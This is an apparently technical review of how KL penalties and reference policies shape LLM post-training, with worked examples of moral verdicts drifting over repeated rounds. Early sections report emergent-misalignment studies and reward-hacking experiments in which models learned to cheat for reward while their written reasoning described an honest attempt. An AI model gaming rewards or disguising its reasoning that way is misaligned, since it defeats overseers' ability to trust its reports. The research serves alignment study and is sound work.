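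A broadly misaligned model predicts bad medical advice better than one that specializes in it, possibly because the narrow model has to detect whether a question is medical, and rare failures raise the loss sharply. Suppose the broad model always gives the harmful word a probability of 80%, for an average loss of 0.22 nats. A narrow model that gives it 90% in 95% of cases, but only 1% in the rest, has a higher average probability but also a higher average loss, about 0.33 nats. This explanation is uncertain because language models usually recognize medical questions easily.

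Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they did not test whether the measures predict how other training will generalize. Their comparison still gives a concrete reason to expect the broad solution to return if training continues without the KL penalty, provided that this solution fits the training data better and only the penalty keeps the model from learning it.

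### What happened after the penalty ended

The researchers tested whether a narrowly misaligned model would stay narrow without the KL term by removing the term and continuing to train on the bad medical advice. The model became broadly misaligned, both when they trained a single vector added to its activations and when they trained a larger set of adapter weights. Adding the KL term to a broadly misaligned model eventually made it narrow. The KL term therefore changed which solution was best while it was present, but did not make the narrow solution stable without it.

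A KL penalty applied only early in training can have lasting effects. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, studied how a model picks up unintended traits from another model's answers. In one experiment, they trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics solutions written in French and tested whether it would then answer English questions in French. Without a penalty, it did so 75% of the time on average over the course of training, compared with 5.5% before training. A KL penalty during the first of three passes through the data held the average to 7.3%, even though the other two passes had no penalty. Mathematical accuracy still rose from 29.3% to 56.4%, close to the 59.1% reached without a penalty. Applying the penalty only during the last pass was much less effective, with a French rate of 39.1%.

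Yanagisawa and colleagues do not know why early protection lasted. Their evidence concerns language and preferences for particular animals, because they could not reliably transmit misalignment in this way. Soligo and colleagues' training data demonstrated harmful advice directly, which may push a model more persistently toward broad misalignment. The contrast suggests that protection can outlast the penalty, but a developer can't assume it will, especially if training continues on the data that caused the problem.

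Conclusions about permanence can also depend on incidental features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after only a few good examples. Much of this apparent recovery depended on differences in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A test of whether an anchor has lasting effects would need to rule out similar artifacts.

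### From harmful examples to rewarded moral judgments

OpenAI reports that emergent misalignment also arose when researchers trained a reasoning model through reinforcement learning instead of imitation. But a KL penalty may have a quite different effect there, because both the reward and the penalty usually apply to the model's own responses. Kaczér and colleagues instead trained and penalized the model on a fixed set of harmful answers, including any it would almost never have written itself.

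Their value of β does not carry over either, because it balances divergence against an imitation loss instead of a reward. In a small test with GRPO, Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with β = 0.1, but fell to 61% with β = 1. They did not measure misalignment in these runs, so the test gives some evidence of how much the penalty limits learning, but none of whether it prevents misalignment.

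*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Open models trained with reinforcement learning consistently learned to cheat for reward, although only some tests showed broad misalignment. Misalignment was greater without a KL penalty. With the penalty, models still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. This is troubling for moral training, where a model could reach a different verdict from the reference policy while its reasoning still resembled the reference policy's.

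The original model's behavior also matters more when training could improve on it. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) examines reinforcement learning in which a checker accepts some exploits as well as correct solutions. In one experiment, raising the KL coefficient β to 0.3 pulled the mix of accepted answers back toward the original model's and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In the emergent misalignment experiments, the original chat model was plainly better than the harmful data, so staying close to it was desirable almost by design. On contested moral questions, staying close to the original model may not be desirable.

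It is also unclear whether a change in moral verdicts would spread in the same way. Betley and colleagues found little broad misalignment when the user had explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, and suggested that the assistant's apparent intent matters. Dubiński and colleagues later found that such training could still cause misalignment on prompts resembling the training data. Learning to forbid promise-breaking does not teach a model to harm anyone, and any side effects might take another form, such as stricter answers about lying or loyalty. The tests in these studies would probably miss such changes. If a model's answers on promise-breaking moved from a 95–5 split to 60–40, and each answer remained polite and reasonable, a judge looking for alignment scores below 30 would find no misalignment.

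## What happens over repeated training rounds

Most of the experiments so far trained a model in a single stage. A developer who repeats the cycle of judging answers, fitting a reward and retraining must also decide which model to use as the penalty's reference in each new round. The reference can stay fixed at the original model, or it can move, so that the model produced by each round becomes the reference for the next. Both choices give the same result in the first round, but by the fifth, a verdict that stays at 12.5% with a fixed reference can reach 89% with a moving one.

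### How rewards add up under a moving reference

The best policy in each round is still the reference multiplied by exp(reward / β), after rescaling. Let π₀ be the original model, πₙ the model after round n, and rₙ the reward in round n. With a fixed reference,

πₙ ∝ π₀ × exp(rₙ / β),

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". The rewards of earlier rounds do not appear. With a moving reference,

πₙ ∝ πₙ₋₁ × exp(rₙ / β).

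The same formula gives πₙ₋₁ in terms of πₙ₋₂, and so on back to the first round. Substituting each into the next gives

πₙ ∝ π₀ × exp((r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / β).

If every round uses the same reward r, the rewards sum to n × r, so n rounds at strength β lead to the same policy as one round from the original model at strength β/n. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves this for a training method that refreshes its reference after each round. The proof assumes that every round reaches its best policy, but real training rounds often don't.

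In the promise example, "not permissible" starts at a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose the judge gives it an advantage of β in every round, so that each round multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. Under a moving reference, its probability rises to 12.5%, 28%, 51%, 74% and 89% over five rounds. It stays at 12.5% after the first round if the reference is fixed, because every round multiplies the same starting odds of 1 to 19.

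The divergence a developer would normally log, between each round's model and the one before, gives little sign of this. It never exceeds about 0.12 nats in any of the five rounds and sums to 0.42, yet the fifth model is 2.3 nats from the original. Smaller steps widen this gap. Ten rounds with half the advantage also end at 89%, but their divergences sum to only about 0.21 nats. A developer who uses a moving reference should therefore keep a frozen copy of the original model to measure against, even if the penalty no longer uses it.

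The choice of anchor also determines whether the effects of earlier rounds persist. If the judge mistakenly favors "not permissible" for three rounds and then becomes neutral, a fixed reference returns the probability of that verdict to 5% in the fourth round, while a moving reference leaves it at 51% until a later reward lowers it. Under a fixed reference, a correction from round two likewise lasts into round five only if the reward in round five still favors it, so the developer has to keep earlier corrections in the reward data.

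On contested questions, a moving reference can turn a modest majority among judges into near-unanimity in the model's verdicts. Suppose the original model splits evenly between two verdicts, the judges prefer one of them 60% of the time, and β = 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale. The first round brings the model to 60%, matching the judges, and a fixed reference keeps it there. A moving reference takes it to 69%, 77%, 84% and 88% over the next four rounds, and to 98% after ten rounds in total, even though the judges are still split 60–40.

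A moving reference can make even very rare verdicts common in the same way. If the original model gives a verdict once in a million answers and that verdict has an advantage of β, its frequency would stay below three in a million under a fixed reference but would reach one half after 14 rounds under a moving one. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* presents this as the main benefit of refreshing the reference when good answers are rare but not absent, since each round samples from a model that writes them more often. This is plainly useful in mathematics, but in moral training its value depends on whether the original model was right to give the verdict so rarely.

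### When the drifting model is also the judge

The examples above hold the judge's preference constant. If the model judges its own answers, the preference may grow as the verdict becomes more common. In an invented example, the advantage for "not permissible" is β × (1 + 2p), where p is the share of the latest model's answers that give that verdict. With a fixed reference, the share rises to 13.7%, 15.8% and 16.4% in successive rounds and settles just under 17%, while with a moving reference it rises to 13.7%, 36%, 76% and 97.5%.

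In this example, the feedback continues under a fixed reference, since the judge still becomes more biased as its verdicts shift, but the reference limits the total shift. The advantage can never exceed 3β, so the verdict's odds can never exceed e³ times their original value, however many rounds the developer runs. A moving reference sets no such limit. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes the same problem in repeated DPO. If noisy preferences have biased one round's model, using that model as the next reference carries the bias into the next objective, and later rounds may amplify it.

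*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) gives a more favorable account of a moving reference. It proves that each round of repeated DPO brings the model closer to π\*, the best policy by the judge's standard. Specifically, KL(π\* ‖ policy) falls by at least the divergence between the new model and the previous one. This guarantees progress if the judge is reliable, but the model will also approach the policy that an unreliable moral judge rates highest. If the judge changes from round to round, there is no single π\* for the model to approach.

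### Why developers move the reference anyway

The usual reason for replacing the reference policy is that a fixed one eventually stops the model from improving. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes long reinforcement learning runs on reasoning problems in which the KL term came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank. The fix was to periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimizer's state.

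*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that, over repeated rounds of preference training on mathematics, models with an updated reference policy beat those with a fixed one by a large margin. A moderate KL penalty worked better than a strong one, which allowed less improvement in each round. But the models' solutions quickly became less varied when the reference was updated. Losing some routes to a correct answer may be acceptable in a mathematics agent, but a model that loses variety on moral questions may be losing minority verdicts.

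*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) argues that resetting the reference can preserve a model's coverage of the best answers. According to the paper, a penalty toward the original model must be weak for the model to improve much, and a weak penalty does not stop the policy from abandoning some good answers. If training solves each round accurately enough and the reference then moves to the latest policy, the model keeps its coverage and still reaches the optimum. This is compatible with the finding that resetting reduces variety, because the result applies only to optimal answers. A verdict that the judge scores slightly lower is not protected and would eventually disappear as the rewards add up.

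In theory, n rounds with a moving reference are equivalent to one round at β/n, so a developer could keep the original reference and lower the penalty instead. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the two methods. One set of runs reset the reference in each round. Another kept the original reference and lowered the penalty to β/i in round i, so that the best policy in each round was the same as with resets. Lowering the penalty worked better than keeping it constant, but not as well as resetting the reference. The paper's proposed explanation is that a penalty toward the latest model keeps the policy near responses on which the reward model has already proved reliable, while a weak penalty toward a distant original does not. The β/n rule therefore describes the result of ideal training, and real training can do better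 or worse depending on the path it takes.

Practical advice is divided on whether to refresh the reference during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes runs in which the reward rose steadily and looked like success while divergence from a frozen reference kept climbing and performance on held-out tests fell, typically between steps 100 and 300. According to the paper, refreshing the reference every 100 steps or so is safe only if the algorithm was designed for it. If the reference is there to preserve what the original model could do, the paper recommends leaving it fixed and either raising β or stopping earlier. This recommendation applies to a developer who wants to preserve moral judgments.

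### A simulation of four rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated rounds using a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the standard of quality, in place of human labelers. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model chose the better answer in each pair, and a much smaller reward model learned from those choices. PPO then trained a 410-million-parameter policy to score well on the small reward model. The researchers ran four rounds, mostly with eight random seeds, and checked whether the gold score rose along with the small model's score.

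They varied what each round inherited from earlier ones:

- The preference data could be the latest batch alone, all batches together, or a sample from all of them that kept the total size constant.
- The reward could come from the latest reward model, from several models whose scores the researchers averaged or took the minimum of, or from one model with averaged weights.
- The policy could start again from the SFT model, continue from the latest policy, or start from a weighted average of the latest policy's weights and the weights from which that policy had started.

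In the first round, the gold score collapsed and turned negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the SFT model. Later rounds largely avoided this because the new reward models had been trained on the kinds of answers the policy now wrote. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and slight overoptimization remained after the fourth. Pooling all the preference data worked best. Combining reward models added little at 70 million parameters but nearly matched pooling at 160 million.

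Restarting each round from the SFT model was the most robust choice for the policy. Wolf and colleagues also consider it the least flexible, because each round discards the previous round's training. Policies that continued from the latest model overoptimized early and did not recover. They overoptimized again in round two, after which their average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four and their answers became less varied. Starting from averaged weights gave steady improvement but could not recover the most severely overoptimized runs.

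These results support repeated judging only if the judge remains reliable. The gold model never changed, so each round provided new, consistent evidence about the policy's latest mistakes. If a model judges its own moral answers, its errors may be the same ones the reward model needs to unlearn, and pooling the data would preserve them. Pooling judgments by the original model or by people would be closer to what Wolf and colleagues tested.

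#### Restarting the weights and resetting the reference

At the start of each round, a developer chooses which weights to train from and, separately, which model the KL penalty uses as its reference. The starting weights matter only because, in practice, training stops before it reaches the best policy.

Wolf and colleagues changed the starting weights and the reference policy together. Policies that started from the SFT model also used it as their reference, and those that started from averaged or latest weights used those same weights as theirs. We therefore cannot tell from their results which choice made the SFT group more robust. The size of the penalty suggests that it was mainly the starting weights. With β = 0.0001, a divergence of 200 nats lowers the reward by only 0.02, which is probably too little to keep a policy close to its reference.

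*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) examines whether a trait grows when a model trains repeatedly on its own outputs. In its DPO experiments, each cycle used its starting model as the reference, so the two changed together. When every cycle started from the initial model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did not amplify either of two traits, one of which was misanthropy. This is encouraging for repeated training on moral judgments, since misanthropy is closer to a moral position than skill at summarizing is. But because both the starting model and the reference were reset each cycle, the result doesn't show that a fixed reference alone would prevent amplification.

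Keeping the reference fixed while continuing to train the same weights is a weaker safeguard than a full restart. As Che and colleagues showed, the penalty barely moves a model that is already nearly certain. Restarting the weights avoids this problem because the model begins the next round with its original 95–5 split, and the penalty only has to limit new movement away from it.

### Partial returns to the original model

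A full restart discards good changes along with bad ones. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023) proposes a partial reset that keeps some of what the model has learned. During training, the developer maintains a moving average of the policy's recent weights, in which older values count for less. At regular intervals, the developer replaces the policy's weights with this average, which moves the policy partway back toward its earlier state, and then resets the average to the original model's weights.

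The second reset keeps the average from gradually losing all trace of the original model. How much of the original remains depends on the settings. If the average keeps 99% of its old value at each step, the original weights make up 37% of it after 100 steps. After 1,000 steps they make up almost nothing, and a reset only returns the policy to an average of its own recent weights.

The method achieved higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps, without changing the training objective. It beat all the baselines on a mock sentiment task, gave the best results to date on a small translation benchmark, and improved a 7-billion-parameter chatbot that answers technical questions. None of these tasks involved moral judgment.

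If a model were trained repeatedly on a judge's moral preferences, Elastic Reset would pull it back at every reset whatever the judge preferred, whereas a large enough reward can always outweigh a penalty. But the resets act on weights, and averaging two models' weights may not produce verdicts halfway between theirs. A developer would therefore have to measure the verdicts after each reset. The timing of the final stop would also matter, because the model just before a reset could be noticeably different from the model just after it.

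### References that follow the policy

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, updated the reference during a single run of DPO or a similar method. In their "soft" version, the reference's weights become a weighted average of the policy's weights and the reference's own at every training step, with weight α on the policy. In the "hard" version, the policy's weights replace the reference's every τ steps. They often used α = 0.6 or τ = 512. With soft updates at α = 0.6, the original model's share of the reference falls to about 1% after five steps.

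One argument for updating the reference during training is based on the shape of the DPO loss. The loss flattens as the policy learns to favor the preferred answers over the rejected ones more strongly than the reference does. If the policy has by then begun to lower the probability of both answers in each pair, as often happens in DPO, the flat loss can make this hard to reverse. The lost probability goes to text unlike anything in the data. Updating the reference to the current policy resets the measured preference to zero and makes the loss steeper again.

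The benefits were large in some settings and absent in others. An 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a general helpfulness test judged by GPT-4, rose from 18.2% with ordinary DPO to 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard ones. With IPO, a related method, it rose from 14.4% to 29.5% and 28.1%, respectively. But in direct comparisons between 6.9-billion-parameter models, soft updates lost to ordinary DPO on both datasets, while hard updates won.

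Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared models at equal divergence from the SFT model. At high divergences, those with updated references scored better on qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. They also ended up further from the SFT model overall. The researchers see no harm in that distance if quality improves, which is reasonable when the goal is a higher helpfulness score. Repeated training on moral judgments has a different aim, and such scores could stay high even if the model's verdict on the promise reversed.

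Moving the reference also restores the gradient of the loss on pairs the model has already learned. If labelers prefer one verdict 60% of the time, DPO with a fixed reference stops raising that verdict's log-probability relative to the other's once the increase reaches ln(1.5)/β. After each hard update of the reference, training on the same data pushes the policy toward the same increase again. Repeated passes over one dataset can therefore cause drift without any new judgments.

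*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) updates the reference only when the policy's estimated divergence from it passes a threshold. Small changes in that threshold can greatly change the outcome. In the promise example, the first round produces a divergence of about 0.043 nats. A threshold of 0.05 would never trigger an update, so the verdict would stay at 12.5%, but a threshold of 0.04 would trigger one after each of the first five rounds, and the verdict would reach 89%. Changes in wording also count toward the threshold, so a shift in style could trigger an update that lets the verdict move further. For moral training, it would make more sense to treat a crossed threshold as a reason to stop and inspect the model than as a reason to make it the new reference.

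### Anchoring to the original and current models together

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, combine the two anchors in one penalty:

β × [α × KL(policy ‖ original) + (1 − α) × KL(policy ‖ current)].

The weight α sets the balance between the original model and the current model, which is the policy just before the update. Setting α = 1 gives a fixed reference, and α = 0 gives a moving one. He and colleagues argue that PPO already keeps the policy close to both models, using the KL penalty for the original and clipping for the current one. As training proceeds, the region close to both models shrinks and may exclude good policies. A single weighted penalty lets the policy move far from the original model while keeping each update small.

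The best policy under this penalty is proportional to

original^α × current^(1 − α) × exp(advantage / β),

where the advantage is a response's reward minus the average. On a log scale, the reference is a weighted average of the two models. Repeating the update with the same reward leads to a simple limit. Each update keeps a fraction 1 − α of the earlier shift in log-odds and adds advantage/β, so the total shift approaches advantage/(αβ). In the long run, then, the joint penalty acts like a fixed reference with strength αβ. The table applies this to the promise example, with an advantage of β in every round.

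| Anchor | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (α = 1) | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Joint, α = 0.5 | 12.5% | 19% | 23% | 26% | 27% | 28% |
| Joint, α = 0.1 | 12.5% | 26% | 44% | 62% | 76% | 99.9% |
| Moving (α = 0) | 12.5% | 28% | 51% | 74% | 89% | 100% |

The original model still limits the outcome when α = 0.5, but mostly just slows the change when α = 0.1. He and colleagues tested different values of β with α = 0.1, which suits their aim of letting the model improve.

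The joint penalty performed better in the experiments. On a helpfulness task, PPO with both KL terms beat the starting model in 88% of comparisons, and in 90% when clipping was added. Standard PPO beat it in 81%. A simpler method from the same study trains on the model's own answers and gives more weight to those with high advantages and to those to which the original model assigns high probability. Across summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness, this method beat the starting model in an average of 92.4% of comparisons, compared with 85.2% for GRPO. On harmlessness, the task closest to moral judgment, the two were nearly equal, at 85.8% and 85.5%.

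He and colleagues also report more reward for a given divergence, but they measured their own method by the weighted mixture of the two divergences. A policy can score low on that mixture because it is close to its own recent version, so the comparison does not show that their method kept the policy closer to the original.

A separate test varied α with β held at 0.05. Lowering α improved performance and lengthened answers until α reached zero. At zero, the model exploited the reward by writing needlessly long responses, 8% of which lacked an end-of-text marker. Even a small weight on the original model prevented this exploitation, while small steps alone did not, since the term for the current model was still in place.

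For a model that judges its own moral answers, any α above zero limits how far repeated training can raise the log-odds of a verdict, whereas a moving reference alone sets no limit. If the judge's advantage for a verdict never exceeds some maximum, the log-odds can never rise by more than that maximum divided by αβ. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, however, an advantage of one point allows a rise of 200, and a rise of 10 is enough to take a verdict from 5% to 99.9%. He et al. also divide advantages by their standard deviation in each batch, so a slight but consistent preference can have as much effect as a strong one if the scores in the batch vary little. A developer who wanted the original model's verdicts to have a substantial influence would need a much larger αβ, and would give up some of the improvement that the joint penalty was designed to allow.

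## How developers choose the strength of the penalty

The formulas for the best policy give the effect of a particular β, but not which β to use. Developers usually choose by experiment. They try several values, aim for a chosen divergence, cap the divergence, or stop training before quality declines. All of these methods need some measure of quality, and contested moral questions have no agreed one. The choice of β therefore partly reflects how far the developer trusts new moral feedback over the old model.

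### Trying several values

The most direct method is to train the same model with several values of β and keep the version that does best on a held-out evaluation. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) did this with DPO on two 7-billion-parameter models in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They scored the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, the helpfulness test judged by GPT-4, and measured ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

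| β | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral | AlpacaEval 2, Tulu 2 | Ranking accuracy, Mistral | Ranking accuracy, Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate text | 70.4% | 68.0% |

The best values of β were 0.01 and 0.02, well below the 0.1 that earlier developers had used for DPO on both models. But halving Tulu's β from 0.02 to 0.01 lowered the model's score below where it started, and halving it again made its output degenerate. Liu and colleagues found that with a smaller β, more tokens had probabilities very different from the reference model's, which probably made the models unstable. This supports the usual interpretation of β in DPO, that a smaller value means a weaker anchor.

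The choice of β also depends on the evaluation a developer uses. Ranking accuracy kept rising as β fell, so a developer who relied on it would have chosen 0.005 and ended up with a broken Tulu model. At β = 0.1, training raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one in 72% of pairs, but the Mistral model gave the preferred answer the higher probability in only half of them. The model had learned much of what the labelers preferred, but the anchor kept it from reversing many of its original rankings. A developer training on moral preferences could likewise see good accuracy on the preference data while the model's most likely verdict stayed the same.

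Liu and colleagues also tried more capable models as the reference. These helped only when they were similar to the model being trained, perhaps in architecture or pretraining data. This suggests that a developer who might want to anchor a model to another whose moral judgments seem better would need the two to be fairly similar.

### Steering toward a target divergence

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. In theory β determines the best policy, and therefore its divergence, so at least some of these runs must have stopped short of it. To make runs comparable, the researchers let β vary during training according to a simple rule:

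error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

Suppose the target is 6 nats, the current divergence is 9 and β is 0.1. The error is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so β rises to 0.102. At 6.3 nats, the error would be 0.05 and β would rise only to 0.1005. Since β can change by at most 2% per update, it needs about 35 updates to double.

Reward can still fall during training with a controller of this kind. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes PPO training with an adaptive β that started at 0.05. The reward began to fall partway through because the policy had moved so far from the reference that the penalty dominated the objective. Without KL control, the final reward was higher, but the final divergence was much higher too.

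For moral training, the larger problem is that the controller lowers β whenever the divergence is below the target, until the policy has moved far enough to reach it. On the promise question alone, with a target of 0.83 nats and no change in wording, the verdicts reach an even split whether judges prefer the rare verdict 95% of the time or only 52%. β settles at 1 in the first case and near 0.027 in the second. The strength of the judges' preference, which is the main evidence that the model should change, no longer affects the final split.

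### Capping the divergence or stopping early

A cap on the KL divergence sets a maximum instead of a target. Cohen and colleagues, for example, gave each episode a fixed budget. But ideal training uses the whole budget whenever moving further would raise the reward, so a weak preference can again move a verdict as far as a strong one. With β fixed at 1, by contrast, a 52% preference raises the probability of the rare verdict only from 5% to 5.4%.

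Developers can also cap the divergence after training. For *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), the researchers tried initial coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4 with an adaptive controller, then discarded every run whose final divergence exceeded 20. In their experience, higher divergence went with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

Early stopping limits divergence by limiting the number of training steps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that divergence in PPO runs without a KL penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A run stopped halfway therefore has about a quarter of the divergence of the full run. To choose when to stop, the developer needs to know how quality changes with divergence.

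### The overoptimization curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured that relationship with a "gold" reward model in place of human labelers, a setup that Wolf and colleagues later used for repeated rounds. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models to predict its labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the score the gold model gave it.

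They used both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a reflects the gain from following the proxy, and b reflects the loss from exploiting its errors. The original paper uses β for b, but this β is not the penalty strength. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning.

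The second formula is very sensitive to b. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at a divergence of about 20 nats. Lowering b to 0.3 moves the peak to about 106 nats. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more training, and even a small error in estimating b can put the predicted peak far from the true one.

The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to n = 60,000 well. Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same divergence.

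The peak occurs at different KL divergences for different methods, because reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain. Gao and colleagues add that a very small but well-targeted change could greatly alter a model's behavior while adding little KL divergence. Reversing a verdict and leaving the rest of the text unchanged would be such a change.

#### Whether a penalty beats early stopping

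Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in PPO. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence from the reference policy, much as stopping the run early would. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably changing the gold score, so it widened the gap between apparent and actual quality. They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

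The comparison also uses average scores over a broad range of instructions, and two policies with the same divergence and average score can still differ on particular questions. If training reaches the optimum of the penalized objective, verdicts with equal scores keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy, but this isn't guaranteed if training stops early.

Later work supports the shape of the curves more clearly than the result about the penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic fit. In the same experiments, models relied more on simple features such as length when they were smaller or had tighter KL budgets. A tightly anchored model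 might learn a superficial habit from a moral judge, such as citing a principle in every answer, before it learned anything more substantial.

The September 2026 edition of Lambert's book states that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence, though training may take more steps to reach it. This claim conflicts with the 2022 result, and the book cites no experiment to support it. The 2026 comparison of reference resets with weaker penalties also found that the training path affected quality. The equivalence with early stopping is therefore best treated as a finding about one setup.

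Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate that covering the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model in each, raises the final gold score by b × d × ln k compared with a single round. The estimate assumes that a and b stay constant, that distances add up across rounds and that the labels stay reliable.

### When a judge only passes or fails answers

Many training tasks have a checker that gives 1 point to an acceptable answer and 0 to any other. For this case, Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the β that produces a chosen pass rate. If a share A of the reference's answers pass and the developer wants a share μ to pass, then

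β = 1 / [ln(μ / (1 − μ)) + ln((1 − A) / A)].

To reach a pass rate of 90%, β must be about 0.23 if the reference passes 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it passes half the time. If the reference already passes 90% of the time, no change is needed and β is infinite. Dymetman therefore considers the target pass rate easier to interpret than β. A developer can estimate the reference's pass rate from a sample of its answers, then calculate the β needed to reach the target.

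As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference model with all failing answers removed. The passing answers keep their relative proportions, and the divergence approaches ln(1/A), where A is the fraction of the reference model's answers that pass. If 10% pass, that is about 2.3 nats. When β is exactly zero, this policy scores no higher than one that always gives the same passing answer.

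The limit is attractive for moral training. Suppose a judge passes every well-reasoned answer to the promise question, whatever its verdict. With a very small β, ideal training would remove the poorly reasoned answers and keep both verdicts in the same proportions as among the reference policy's well-reasoned answers.

Real models may be unable to reach the ideal distribution. Dymetman gives an example using sequences of three symbols, which pass if the first and last symbols match. The trained model could use only the second symbol to choose the third, so it could not reproduce the ideal distribution. It put 97% of its probability on three of the nine passing sequences at β = 0.2, and on just one at β = 0.1. Other versions of the same restricted model came much closer to the ideal distribution but passed less often, and a small β makes the pass rate outweigh everything else.

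A model without this restriction could represent the ideal distribution, but training from the original model still collapsed when β was small. Starting from a model already trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. This example has only 27 possible sequences, and Dymetman presents the general argument as a qualitative prediction. Even so, the result suggests lowering β in stages and checking at each stage whether the model still gives minority verdicts.

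### Current practice

In *Lecture 10* of his 2026 course on post-training, Lambert describes a move away from adaptive controllers toward a small fixed β, or none. TRL, a widely used training library, has removed its adaptive controller. The table gives some stated values of β, which are not directly comparable because the effect of β depends on the training method and the scale of the rewards.

| System or study | Training | β |
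|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries | PPO | 0.1 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | PPO | 0.03 |
| Zephyr and Tulu 2 | DPO | 0.1 |
| open-instruct, current default | reinforcement learning | 0.05 |
| GLM-5, Kimi K3 and TMax | reinforcement learning for agents | no penalty |

The penalty remains common in training on human preferences, but developers of reasoning models often dropped it so that the models could learn more. Lambert explains that checkable rewards are much harder to overoptimize than learned reward models. GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version omits the penalty.

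Newer regularization addresses a different kind of drift, between the policy that writes the answers and the one that the developer is updating. The two can differ in long tasks with many tool calls, because the answers may come from a slightly older copy or from software that computes probabilities a little differently. TMax became less stable in tasks with more than ten assistant turns, but not in tasks with fewer than five. One remedy, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization, estimates how far the two policies differ on each token and excludes tokens where the difference is too large.

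These methods, like PPO's clipping, do not anchor a model to its original moral judgments. The usual reason for dropping the reference also applies poorly to moral questions, because a learned model or a person normally judges the answers, rather than a reliable checker.

### Choosing β without a gold score

Gao and colleagues could locate a peak because their gold model defined quality. They note that their setup captures the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. One of their examples happens to illustrate the second mismatch. For a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, best-of-10 sampling chose the correct answer, "A sponge", while best-of-30,000 chose an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly higher.

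A developer of moral training can still check whether the reward matches human judgment by collecting fresh human judgments as the policy changes. If the reward keeps rising while people stop preferring the new answers, β is too low or training has gone on too long. But this test sets only a lower limit on β. Ziegler and colleagues warn that evaluation by the labelers who supplied the training data shows only that the model satisfies those labelers. Such a test would tend to favor a low β, while a test based on the original model's verdicts would favor a high one, and neither can establish which verdicts are better.

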